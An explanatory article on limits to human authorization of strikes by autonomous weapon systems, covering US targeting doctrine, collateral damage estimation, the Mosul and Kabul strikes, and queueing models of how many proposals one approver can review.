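# How many weapon engagements one person can approve: limits on human authorization of attacks by autonomous systems

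## What does it mean to approve an engagement, and where does the bottleneck arise?

In military usage, an engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or a defined group of targets. Increasingly, an uncrewed vehicle carries the weapon, and software rather than a soldier first picks out the target. Many armed forces then require a person to authorize the attack. The machine's request for authorization is a proposal (military sources often write "nomination"), and the person who answers it is the approver.

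One person can examine only so many proposals in an hour. This limit mattered less when every drone had its own crew. A Predator or a Shadow needed two people per aircraft, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), though by then the US military already wanted one person to run several aircraft. Ukraine now uses drone swarm systems in combat, according to *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026). At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may become too fast for people to check, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

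The value of an approval depends on how the person reached it. In a considered approval, the person has checked the target's identity, the expected harm to civilians and the authority to strike, and could realistically have refused. In rubber-stamping, which can look the same from outside, the person approves almost regardless of whether the proposal is right.

### One proposal, from detection to damage assessment

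Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck parked beside a tree line. *JP 3-60* (2018), a US Department of Defense manual of joint targeting doctrine, divides what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the "find" step, a sensor detects the truck and a person or software classifies it as a possible target. Software now does much of this. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, computer-vision models label objects in live drone or satellite video and box them in yellow on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. "Fix" means pointing more sensors at the truck to establish what and where it is. This step should yield positive identification (reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target) and an estimate of how long the truck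 will stay within reach. "Track" means keeping it in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

A person approves or rejects the attack in the fourth step, "target". First, the staff check the truck against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of protected places. They choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, and someone with the authority to approve the attack then decides. If they approve it, the order goes out to the aircraft ("engage"), and afterward someone checks what the weapon did ("assess").

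According to the Department of Defense manual, the fourth step can take a long time because it contains so many requirements. But when the system that spots a target can also shoot at it, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, and a much abbreviated approval may follow. An armed drone is such a system, so the doctrine already allows abbreviated approval for a type of vehicle that is growing in number.

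All this describes dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that appear or change too late for the planned cycle. In deliberate targeting, staff have built a file on the target in advance, and the same steps mostly confirm decisions they have already made. The approver may therefore need little time on the day to review a proposal against a planned target, though other people spent a good deal of time on it earlier.

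Automation has sped up most of this sequence. Drew Cukor, who founded the programme behind Maven, told an interviewer that before such tools, about 97 percent of the effort went into assembling the data and 3 percent into analysing it. A Maven user can now select a detected target, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all on one screen. CSIS holds that this speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing, and it gives no rate of wrong targets before or after the change. Automation has clearly reduced the work before and after the judgement, which leaves the judgement as the slow part.

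### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role in an engagement in terms of a "loop", a cycle of decision and action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), set out definitions that are still widely used. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both while supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. The Pentagon called the on-the-loop kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2013). Sari (2026) observes that most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on this same capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention.

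Engineers who study operators use two more exact terms. Under management by consent, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves. Under management by exception, the computer announces an action and carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time. On the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, Cummings and colleagues place management by consent at levels 4–5 and management by exception at level 6. At level 1 the person does everything, and from level 7 up the person has no part in the decision.

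When an approver falls behind, attacks wait under management by consent but go ahead under management by exception. The bottleneck therefore arises only under consent, and a force can always remove it by switching to exception, though nobody will then examine some of the attacks. Ukraine has accepted this in air defence. Its Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without human approval for each intercept, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on Ukraine's experience, argues that insisting on approval during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. That argument is good for shooting down drones, but it applies poorly to attacks on trucks and buildings, where there may be people inside.

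Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which loop the speaker means, and readers of official statements should know this. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, describes a radar-guided air-to-air missile that has a human in the loop when the pilot decides to launch it, but not when it finds its own way to the target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone that picked and bombed its own target in 2026 relied on a map drawn by a person. Someone could honestly describe the map-maker as in the loop, although no person chose the target.

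In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum level of involvement, so it covers both a person who studied the target for twenty minutes and one who tapped "yes" after one second. DiNapoli would replace it with "meaningful human control", a standard that is also disputed. Human Rights Watch recognized part of the problem in 2012, when it counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to make a difference. For approving engagements, the useful definition of the loop is limited to the single attack. It covers whether a person approved this weapon against this target beforehand, and on what basis.

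### The analyst, the commander and the operator

Even when the loop is defined that narrowly, several different people may give approval. An analyst validates a detection by confirming that the object in the yellow box is a rocket launcher. A commander authorizes a strike by deciding that the force may and should attack it. An operator releases the weapon. Newspapers and officials use "human approval" for any of these steps, which take very different amounts of time.

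In the usual dynamic strike by a Predator or Reaper, one person approves the attack and another fires the weapon. *Cleared hot*, Thompson's US Air Force account of how the crews attack, describes the steps. The drone's crew finds a target and tells a joint terminal attack controller, the specialist who directs aircraft on behalf of ground troops. The controller takes it to the ground force commander. The commander works with a military lawyer and a targeteer, who estimates the collateral damage, and then seeks approval from the first one-star general up the chain. The general therefore relies on checks by half a dozen others. Once the general agrees, the controller passes the attack instructions to the crew, the pilot fires, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target. The process takes from a few minutes to several hours. Thompson was writing for the wing's public affairs office,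 so the account describes how the Air Force wants the procedure to work.

It is easy to underestimate how much approvers rely on such checks. After fieldwork that included interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, Ekelhof (2018) estimates in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that intelligence staff perform perhaps 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The figure is rough, and Ekelhof hedges it. If it is anywhere near right, a commander's two-minute approval may be reasonable when a competent staff supports it, but close to worthless when only a classifier does.

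Confusing the roles also leads people to misread the numbers. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people then validate targets and decide which ones warrant scarce munitions. The 12,000 figure counts detections, so it doesn't measure how many requests to fire people receive or how many they authorize.

In some units the three roles have already merged. Alexei Hoffman, a former US Army forward observer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, watched two Ukrainian soldiers run an artillery mission in Zaporizhzhia in 2023. One flew the drone while the other watched the feed, checked for friendly troops, talked to the gun crew and corrected their aim. The sequence took ninety seconds. American software is moving toward a similar arrangement. Project Shrike, which Army Futures Command built, identifies a target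 in a drone feed and writes the fire mission, which a soldier accepts or rejects on a screen. Hoffman favours giving this authority to a trained soldier, but complains that no Army publication sets out what the person approving the mission must know.

According to the same article, a former member of a Ukrainian drone team found that arranging a strike could take more than thirty minutes, much of it spent making sure that one team's control link did not jam another's. By Hoffman's reckoning, that time went to traffic, not approval. The time from detection to strike is therefore a poor guide to how long anyone spent deciding, since approval may be very quick even when the strike is slow.

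### What the approver has to be satisfied of

The person who authorizes an attack has three duties under the law of armed conflict. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military gain. Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians by doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon and timing that endanger them least, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

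Each duty requires its own work. Positive identification serves distinction. Collateral damage estimation, the procedure for predicting civilian harm before a strike, informs the judgement about proportionality, which the commander must still make. The duty of precaution can continue after approval. Thompson explains that if civilians appear after a Reaper has fired, the controller can order an abort, and the sensor operator then uses the laser to steer the missile to empty ground. An approver who has moved on to the next proposal cannot notice those civilians.

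These duties also explain why people approve engagements one at a time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) argues that the user of a weapon that picks its own targets does not know which target it will hit, or when or where, yet the law requires the user to be reasonably certain of the attack's effects. A proposal lets a person assess the particular target, but this helps meet the legal requirement only if that person has time to look. A commander who decides how many vehicles one approver must serve therefore also largely decides how much checking is "feasible".

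### Ten vehicles and one approver

Suppose ten vehicles are searching an area and each makes three proposals an hour. The approver then faces 30 decisions an hour, or 240 over an eight-hour shift. That leaves two minutes for each decision, assuming the approver takes no breaks and has no other tasks. With twenty vehicles, it leaves one minute.

The number of proposals would not grow in strict proportion to the number of drones. Ten drones over an empty plain would generate none, and three drones over one truck might generate three proposals to attack the same truck. But each added drone brings its own sensors and software, while the approver's attention stays the same. The approver also cannot read two proposals at once. Cummings and colleagues cite the "single-channel" theory from 1950s psychology, that people cannot perform fast tasks concurrently, and warn that management by consent can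 saturate an operator because that one person must approve every action. A second approver would help, but if the rules reserve the decision for a general, as in the Air Force account, a second general may not be available.

If a proper review takes five minutes (an illustrative figure), one person can review 12 proposals an hour. At three proposals per vehicle per hour, four vehicles take up all of that person's time. With ten vehicles, 18 of the 30 proposals made each hour go unanswered.

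If the approver keeps spending five minutes on each proposal, 72 proposals are waiting after four hours. The last of them will be answered six hours later, by which time the truck has driven off or fired. Uneven arrivals lengthen the waits and cause them well before the approver is fully occupied. Commanders notice this failure quickly because they can count the targets that got away.

If the approver keeps pace instead, each review takes two minutes when it needs five. The three lost minutes would have gone to identifying the target, estimating civilian harm or considering whether to refuse. Hardly anyone will notice this for some time, because no targets escape while awaiting an answer and the log shows 30 proposals and 30 human decisions every hour, as the rules require.

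## How long does it take to identify a target and estimate the harm to civilians?

The five minutes per review in that example was an assumption. The actual time depends mostly on how much of the work other people finish before the proposal reaches the reviewer. US doctrine describes in some detail who does that work and when.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

*JP 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual (2018), divides both deliberate and dynamic targeting into two groups. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, which either have a fixed time of attack or are "on call", meaning that the staff have planned the attack and are waiting for the target to turn up. Dynamic targeting deals with "targets of opportunity", which are either known objects that nobody selected for the current cycle or things that nobody expected to find. The same rocket launcher could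 belong to any of the four groups, and the approver's task would be quite different in each.

| Step | Planned target | Target of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts pick it out while studying the enemy's forces | A sensor or crew detects it during operations |
| Identify | Analysts identify it for the file, and someone confirms this before the attack | Staff turn sensors on it and identify it while it is in view |
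| Check the law and the rules of engagement | A validation board or similar body does this in advance | Operations staff do it on the spot |
| Choose a weapon | Planners compare the available weapons against the target's weak points | Staff choose from what is within reach |
| Estimate civilian harm | Trained analysts make a formal estimate | Analysts do it if there is time; otherwise a controller, observer or aircrew makes a quick one |
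| Approve | A commander approves a ranked list of targets | Someone with the authority approves this one attack |

On the day of the attack, the crew and staff must still confirm that a planned target is at the location in its file, that attacking it still serves a purpose and that the surroundings haven't changed. With a target of opportunity, they must do everything in the right-hand column before the target leaves. On-call targets fall in between, since the staff prepare them deliberately but usually attack them by the dynamic procedure.

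A commander who approves a list of planned targets authorizes many engagements in one decision. A large number of approved strikes is therefore weak evidence of haste if most of the targets were planned, but much stronger evidence if most were targets of opportunity.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the same general standard of intelligence work for both kinds, but accept that staff may know less about a target of opportunity when they attack it. The staff need enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. How much is enough is a matter of judgement, so a hurried approver can accept less without breaking any explicit rule.

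Even in planned targeting, there are too few people to check every target thoroughly. If a commander thinks analysts may be wrong about what a building is used for, the intelligence agencies can "vet" the target by independently checking its description. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because this would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases.

### What establishes positive identification

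US forces identify a planned target twice, once while developing its file and again just before the attack. They identify a target of opportunity during the "fix" step. A related check, combat identification, continues through the engagement in case something changes.

Several kinds of evidence can establish a target's identity. Someone may recognize the object by eye, or electronic support equipment may pick up its radar or radio emissions. Identification-friend-or-foe systems send a query and wait for a coded reply, while "non-cooperative" techniques identify an object from its physical signature, without a reply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the instruction on estimating civilian harm, also lists devices that read biometric data, for when the target is a particular person.

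Some targets can be identified quickly. A rocket launcher has a distinctive shape, and an analyst can recognize a known air-defence radar when it transmits. An ordinary car is far harder. A camera can show that it is a white Toyota, but the car is a lawful target only because of who is driving it or what it carries, and the camera may show neither. An analyst then has to connect that car with an informant's report, an intercepted call or an address. Identification might take seconds for the launcher and a day for the car, so an average of the two would be useless for planning an approver's workload.

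Each combatant command (the US headquarters responsible for a region or function) sets its own identification requirements, but in every command the estimate of civilian harm must stop if nobody has identified the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The rest of the procedure mostly predicts harm to people near the target, so even an accurate prediction is little help when the target itself is misidentified, for example when it is a family car.

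### The five levels of the damage estimate

Normally, a trained analyst makes the estimate and the approver receives the result. The 2015 instruction reduces the method to five questions. Has someone identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? Would that harm be excessive, or must a higher commander decide?

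The analyst answers them by drawing a circle around the target at the weapon's "collateral effects radius", the distance beyond which the danger drops below a set threshold. A joint technical group publishes this distance for each weapon. If nothing protected lies inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. If something does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon generally allow a smaller circle.

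At Level 1, the analyst answers the first two questions using one circle wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. The analyst confirms that someone has identified the target, outlines it on an image, checks that the rules of engagement allow the attack and assesses whether civilians also use or run the place. The analyst then searches the circle for homes, protected sites and human shields. Finally, the analyst checks for chemical, biological or radiological hazards and for wider damage to health or the environment.

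This work requires a no-strike list, a map of the target and fairly recent imagery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. By 2015, an analyst without imagery from the past 90 days had to tell the commander about the added risk. Under either rule, the imagery could be too old to show a family that had moved in the week before.

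Levels 2, 3 and 4 deal with the third question, whether another weapon or method would spare the civilians. At Level 2, the analyst assumes a precision-guided weapon without choosing the warhead. At Level 3, the analyst needs to know the warhead and fuze, and for some weapons the aircraft or gun that will deliver it. In Levels 1 through 3, the edge of the circle marks where a standing, unprotected person's chance of a serious wound falls below 10 percent.

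Level 4 assumes instead that the civilians are indoors. The threshold becomes less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings, and bombs must generally explode underground or inside the target so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The analyst now has to know what the neighbouring houses are made of, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "time consuming and intelligence intensive". If people gather outdoors within the Level 3 circle, at a market for example, the case goes to Level 5 whatever the houses are made of.

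Level 5 produces a number of casualties. For each building or gathering place that the weapon would affect, the analyst calculates:

estimated casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose a one-storey house covers 1,500 square feet and a quarter of it, 375 square feet, lies inside the circle. If the regional table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet at night (an invented density), the analyst counts three people. If part of the house is in the inner half of the circle, the casualty factor is 1 and the estimate is three casualties. If the house touches only the outer half, the factor is 0.25 and the result is 0.75, which the analyst rounds up to one.

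The density in this example comes from a table of how many people such buildings hold by day and by night, not from a count. If someone has watched the place long enough to supply a better figure, that figure replaces the one from the table. The Joint Chiefs warn commanders never to treat the result as a precise casualty count, but it is still better than a guess if the approver knows where it came from.

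Some targets need a Level 5 estimate even when the area around them is empty. They include targets that civilians also use, targets with human shields, and sites whose destruction would spread chemicals.

The estimate of civilian harm also determines who may approve the attack. Under the 2015 instruction, the rules of engagement set a threshold for expected civilian casualties, called the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". If the estimate was at or below that value, it counted as low, and the commander named in the rules of engagement for such cases could approve the attack. If it was higher, only the Secretary of Defense or the President could approve the attack, unless orders had delegated that power.

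The work per proposal therefore depends heavily on where the vehicles are searching. A truck on an empty plain may need only Level 1. If the same truck is parked in a village, an analyst may have to consider the fuze, what the walls are made of, and whether families are asleep nearby. A force that tests its approvers in the desert will learn little about how many proposals they could handle in a town.

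Software helps with the drawing and the arithmetic. The 2009 instruction authorized two programs by name, and the 2015 text lets analysts work with or without an automated tool. According to a 2019 Air Force document reported by Defense Daily, a trade publication, the services had to use another program, DCiDE, for these estimates. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that such programs need direct input from trained analysts.

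### Shortcuts and omissions

If there is no time for a formal estimate, a ground controller, forward observer or aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode with increased risk. They want at least one person in the approval chain to be a certified analyst, and they don't normally allow field estimates to include Level 4 analysis, which covers people inside nearby buildings. Field estimates are therefore weakest in towns.

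For moving targets, staff can do some of the work early by drawing the circles around the houses along a likely route instead of around the vehicle. The estimate at that level is low while the vehicle is between circles and high when it enters one. The person watching can then simply check whether the vehicle is inside a circle, though it may be somewhere else when the missile arrives.

The method also assumes that the weapon works and that the strike sets off no other explosions at the target. It doesn't cover tank guns and other direct-fire ground weapons, or aircraft cannon and rockets up to 105 millimetres, although the law of war still applies to them. Most important for an approver, it doesn't count unpredictable passers-by, such as people walking or driving past. Nobody can look up their number in a table, so someone has to observe the scene shortly before the weapon is released.

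Several of these gaps affected a strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. Two snipers on the second floor of a building were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres. According to military documents described by Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners skipped the informal damage estimate just before the attack because the threat was immediate and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were likely to be there. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating general concluded that the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there and would have refused if he had.

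A hurried estimate might not have saved the civilians, because the planners had no current video and the estimation method does not account for secondary explosions. But skipping the estimate removed a chance for somebody to ask who was in the building.

Even when people have time to estimate harm, their estimates may be inaccurate. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm, found that nobody had ever calibrated the formal process against the results of real strikes, according to the same article. The military could be overestimating harm in some situations and underestimating it in others. The Pentagon replied, in a separate Defense Daily report, that the process is rigorous. It said that it updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, and that it sees no need for statistics on how well the software performs in operations. Lewis has the stronger argument,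 because updating the blast data cannot show whether analysts tend to miss families in basements. Finding that out would require comparing predictions with outcomes.

The 2015 text is no longer current. It had already dropped a check on minimum target size from Level 2 and reworded the first of the five questions to make clear that identification is not mainly the damage analyst's job. Defense Daily reports that the US military removed the casualty cut-off value in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that without such a value, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they will accept. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-60* refers instead to each theatre's criteria for "sensitive" targets and states that the decision must not rest on a casualty estimate alone.

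The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites CJCSI 3160.01E, an edition dated 31 July 2024. The school still teaches five levels, with essentially the same names as in 2015. The basic sequence has evidently survived, but a course outline is not enough to tell whether the thresholds, radii or approval rules have changed, so it would be unwise to quote the 2015 rule on who approves a "high" estimate as if it were still in force.

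### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed at least 182 people, US forces believed that another attack was imminent. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that US forces had collected more than 60 pieces of intelligence about the threat and that as many as six Reaper drones had followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours (Romo, 2021). A Reaper then fired a Hellfire missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. According to Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*, he had been carrying water containers, which US forces mistook for explosives.

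Six aircraft over eight hours could have recorded up to 48 hours of video, far more than any approver of drone-swarm attacks is likely to have for each target. That video did not prevent the mistake, which was probably in connecting the original intelligence to a specific house and a specific car, according to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike. Said, whose remarks to reporters are quoted by the defence publisher Janes, saw no reason to doubt the intelligence itself.

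Once the team had made that connection, further watching could easily strengthen it. A man loading containers into a car looks innocent or sinister depending on who the viewer thinks he is. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Said blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all start from the same wrong belief.

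The generals disagreed about whether eight hours was a long time. McKenzie had said that the strike was not rushed. Said concluded that the compressed schedule made careful intelligence analysis difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. Both could be right, because a team can watch a car for eight hours and perhaps still not have enough time to check independently whose it is. Said also noted that the review had weeks to study data that the strike team had to absorb in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. But the reviewers also knew the outcome, so their findings can't show that the original team would have caught the error if it had had weeks as well.

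The check for civilians was much shorter than the check on identity. Drone operators spent at most four to five minutes watching the courtyard where the car stopped, according to the Houston broadcaster ABC13. In that time the driver got out and a child was parking the car, with other children in the car and the courtyard. Said's review found evidence of a child in video from two minutes before the launch. An official defended the decision as meeting the "reasonable certainty" standard but conceded that this does not mean complete certainty.

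Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how crews check for civilians before firing. None of these simply extends the time spent watching. Assigning someone to argue that the car was the wrong target might have helped more than adding four more drones.

Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct how the team spent those eight hours. The Pentagon released a fact sheet but kept Said's report classified. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023), the New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages from another military investigation of the strike.

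### What the published times measure

Published figures for "how long a strike takes" range from ninety seconds to most of a day, largely because they measure different things.

| Time | Case | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 minutes | Practice estimates at the Joint Targeting School | One damage estimate by a trainee |
| A few minutes to several hours | Predator and Reaper strikes, in the US Air Force account by Thompson | The whole process, from finding the target to firing |
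| 90 seconds | Two Ukrainian soldiers directing artillery in 2023 | The whole fire mission, including correcting the aim |
| More than 30 minutes | A Ukrainian drone team | Arranging a strike, much of it to avoid jamming another team |
| About 8 hours | Kabul | Following the car and deciding what it was |
| 4 to 5 minutes at most | Kabul | Watching the courtyard before the strike |

The first figure is an average from the school's schedule of 24 main practice exercises over ten class hours, or 25 minutes each, probably including some discussion. Four introductory exercises, limited to Levels 1 to 4, are scheduled for an hour and a half in total, or about 22 minutes each. Experienced analysts with good software should be faster than these students. But war is messier than an exercise, and the time does not include finding the target or establishing who is in it.

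Deliberate targeting has no comparable single duration. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the planning cycle as "not time-constrained", and analysts may return to a target's folder many times before anyone attacks it. The detailed manual for dynamic targeting, the faster kind, is ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). It is restricted, so the public cannot see any planning times it contains.

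None of the figures in the table isolates the time an approver spent examining one proposal. Dividing the length of a shift by the number of strikes gives only the most time an approver could have spent on each.

### A two-minute review

Without a measured figure, the calculation of how many proposals one person can examine has to start from an assumed one. Suppose that the staff or the software have already prepared a damage estimate, that the approver has live video, and that a proposal appears on the screen. The approver's own work might then divide up like this:

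| Part of the review | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Reading the proposal | 20 seconds |
| Checking the target's identity | 40 seconds |
| Looking for civilians and reading the damage estimate | 45 seconds |
| Confirming the authority to strike and the choice of weapon | 15 seconds |
| Total | 120 seconds |

All four times are assumptions rather than measurements, but they correspond to real tasks. Forty seconds is enough to compare the video with the software's label and look at one other piece of evidence, such as a radio emission. Forty-five seconds allows the approver to check around the target for people the formal estimate could not have predicted. The approver spends the last fifteen seconds confirming that they may authorize this kind of attack and that the weapon on the screen is the one used in the estimate, since a different warhead or fuze can invalidate the estimate.

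Two minutes is a low estimate. The Kabul operators had up to five minutes for the courtyard alone, roughly six times the 45 seconds allowed here, and still missed the children. Two minutes leaves no time to rewind the video, call an analyst or wait for a car to pass, while the five minutes in the earlier example would allow one or two of these. The estimate also assumes that refusing takes no longer than approving, which is doubtful if a commander will ask why.

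A low figure is useful for finding a limit, because it favours those who think that one person can approve a great many attacks. If careful review really takes longer than two minutes, one person can examine fewer than the 30 proposals an hour that this pace allows. (In air defence the whole engagement may last only seconds, so a review of this kind is impossible.)

The two-minute review also depends on earlier preparation. An average practice estimate takes a student about twelve times as long as the whole review. The approver can spend 45 seconds on civilians only because an analyst, or a similarly trustworthy program, has already worked through the circles and the buildings.

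## How many requests can one person handle before the queue outlasts the targets?

If a careful review takes two minutes, one person who never pauses can complete 30 an hour. That person can still fall behind when 30 proposals arrive in an hour, because they arrive at uneven intervals and an approver with nothing to do at 10:05 can't save those minutes for a rush at 10:20. Some proposals have to wait, and some targets will leave before the approver reviews them.

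Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how many requests one person can handle in time. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed its classic models in the 1910s to measure congestion in telephone exchanges. Here the approver replaces the exchange as the "server", and requests replace the calls.

### Waiting for one approver

In the model, the arrival rate, λ, is the number of proposals that reach the approver per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number the approver could review per hour with no idle time. If each review takes two minutes, μ is 30. Dividing λ by μ gives the utilization, ρ, which is the share of the approver's time spent reviewing. At 20 proposals an hour, ρ is two-thirds, so the approver spends 40 minutes of each hour reviewing.

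Little's law connects the length of a queue to the delay in it:

average number of open proposals = λ × average time each one stays open

If 20 proposals arrive per hour and each stays open for six minutes (a tenth of an hour), two are open on average. This relation, Little's law, holds for almost any queue that isn't growing without limit. A commander who knows how many proposals are open on average and how fast they arrive can work out the average delay without timing any of them.

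Predicting the delay in advance takes stronger assumptions. The simplest model, which textbooks label M/M/1, has one server and an unlimited queue. Proposals arrive at random, independently of each other, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The approver takes the oldest proposal first. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA study that applies the model to one remote pilot with several aircraft, call these assumptions "quite restrictive" but defend them as a workable approximation. They lead to two short formulas:

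mean wait before review = ρ / (μ − λ)

chance of waiting longer than t = ρ · exp(−(μ − λ)t)

At 20 proposals an hour, the mean wait is 4 minutes (two-thirds divided by 10, or a fifteenth of an hour), and 29 percent of proposals wait more than 5 minutes. At 27 an hour, the mean wait is 18 minutes, and 70 percent wait more than 5 minutes.

| Proposals per hour | Utilization | Mean wait | Share waiting over 5 minutes |
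|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 6% |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 49% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 70% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 89% |

Even when the mean wait is short enough, many proposals can still wait too long. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats human oversight as structurally too slow once the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still undo the action. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so the nearest equivalent for a weapon is the proposal's expiry time, the period before the target moves, hides or shoots. If targets stay put for five minutes, an approver who receives 20 proposals an hour passes this test because the mean wait is four minutes, but more than a quarter of the proposals would wait more than five.

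### Why the wait grows so steeply

Going from 20 proposals an hour to 27 adds about a third to the work but makes the wait four and a half times as long, because backlogs take longer to clear. Suppose five proposals have piled up. At 20 an hour, the approver can finish ten more per hour than arrive, so the backlog clears in about half an hour. At 27 an hour, the margin is only three, and clearing it takes an hour and 40 minutes. At 29, it takes five hours, and another cluster will almost certainly arrive before then.

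At 30 requests an hour, average demand exactly equals the approver's average capacity. The approver can't make up time spent idle, so the expected backlog keeps growing.

Saephan and Sadler's calculations for air taxi pilots show the same curve. They took the length of radio calls from a simulator study in which each pilot handled four or twelve aircraft. They then simulated a thousand half-hour sessions for each fleet size to find how often calls came due. Going from four aircraft to twelve tripled the number of calls, raised utilization from 28 to 80 percent, and increased the calculated mean wait nearly tenfold, from 5.8 seconds to 56.

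### When targets don't wait

Trucks drive off, so an unlimited queue in which they wait indefinitely is a poor model of a battlefield. Barrer (1957), in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks*, studied customers who stay for a fixed time and then leave whether or not anyone has served them. Barrer worked for the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group in Washington, so the customers presumably represented military targets.

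An Australian defence report, Bocquet (2005), in *Queueing Theory with Reneging*, collects the formulas for such queues. Suppose that every proposal lapses after a fixed time τ unless the approver has begun to review it. For one approver, the result simplifies to:

share that lapses = ρ(1 − ρ)E / (1 − ρ²E), where E = exp(−(μ − λ)τ)

(When λ equals μ, the share is 1/(2 + μτ).) In this formula ρ is still λ/μ, but it can now exceed 1 because it measures the work that arrives, and the approver no longer does all of it.

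With a five-minute expiry time, 12 percent of proposals lapse at 20 an hour. If proposals never expired, 29 percent would wait more than five minutes. The share that lapses is lower because each lapsed proposal shortens the wait for those behind it. At 27 an hour, 19 percent lapse, or about five every hour. The approver completes the other 22 and is busy only 73 percent of the time, so idle time does not show that the approver is keeping up with the proposals.

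Expiry keeps the queue finite at any arrival rate λ because unanswered proposals eventually lapse, but it can't raise the rate of completed reviews above μ. At 60 proposals an hour, the approver reviews about 29 and 31 lapse. At 120 an hour, 30 are reviewed and 90 lapse. In heavy overload, the share reviewed is μ/λ, however long the targets stay. Bocquet finds a very similar pattern when expiry times vary randomly around an average.

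Under management by consent, the 31 lapsed proposals lead to no attack, which is also the default that *SARC* requires. Under management by exception, all 31 would go ahead unexamined.

The calculations so far assume that a proposal cannot expire once its review has begun. Real targets can leave during the review, which makes taking the oldest proposal first a very poor policy in overload, because the approver keeps reaching proposals with only seconds left. Suppose that every review takes exactly two minutes and that each target stays for five minutes in total, including the wait and the review. Bocquet's formulas then give 19 completed reviews an hour when 30 proposals arrive per hour, 12 when 60 arrive and 5 when 90 arrive. In the last case the approver is working almost constantly, mostly on trucks that disappear before the decision.

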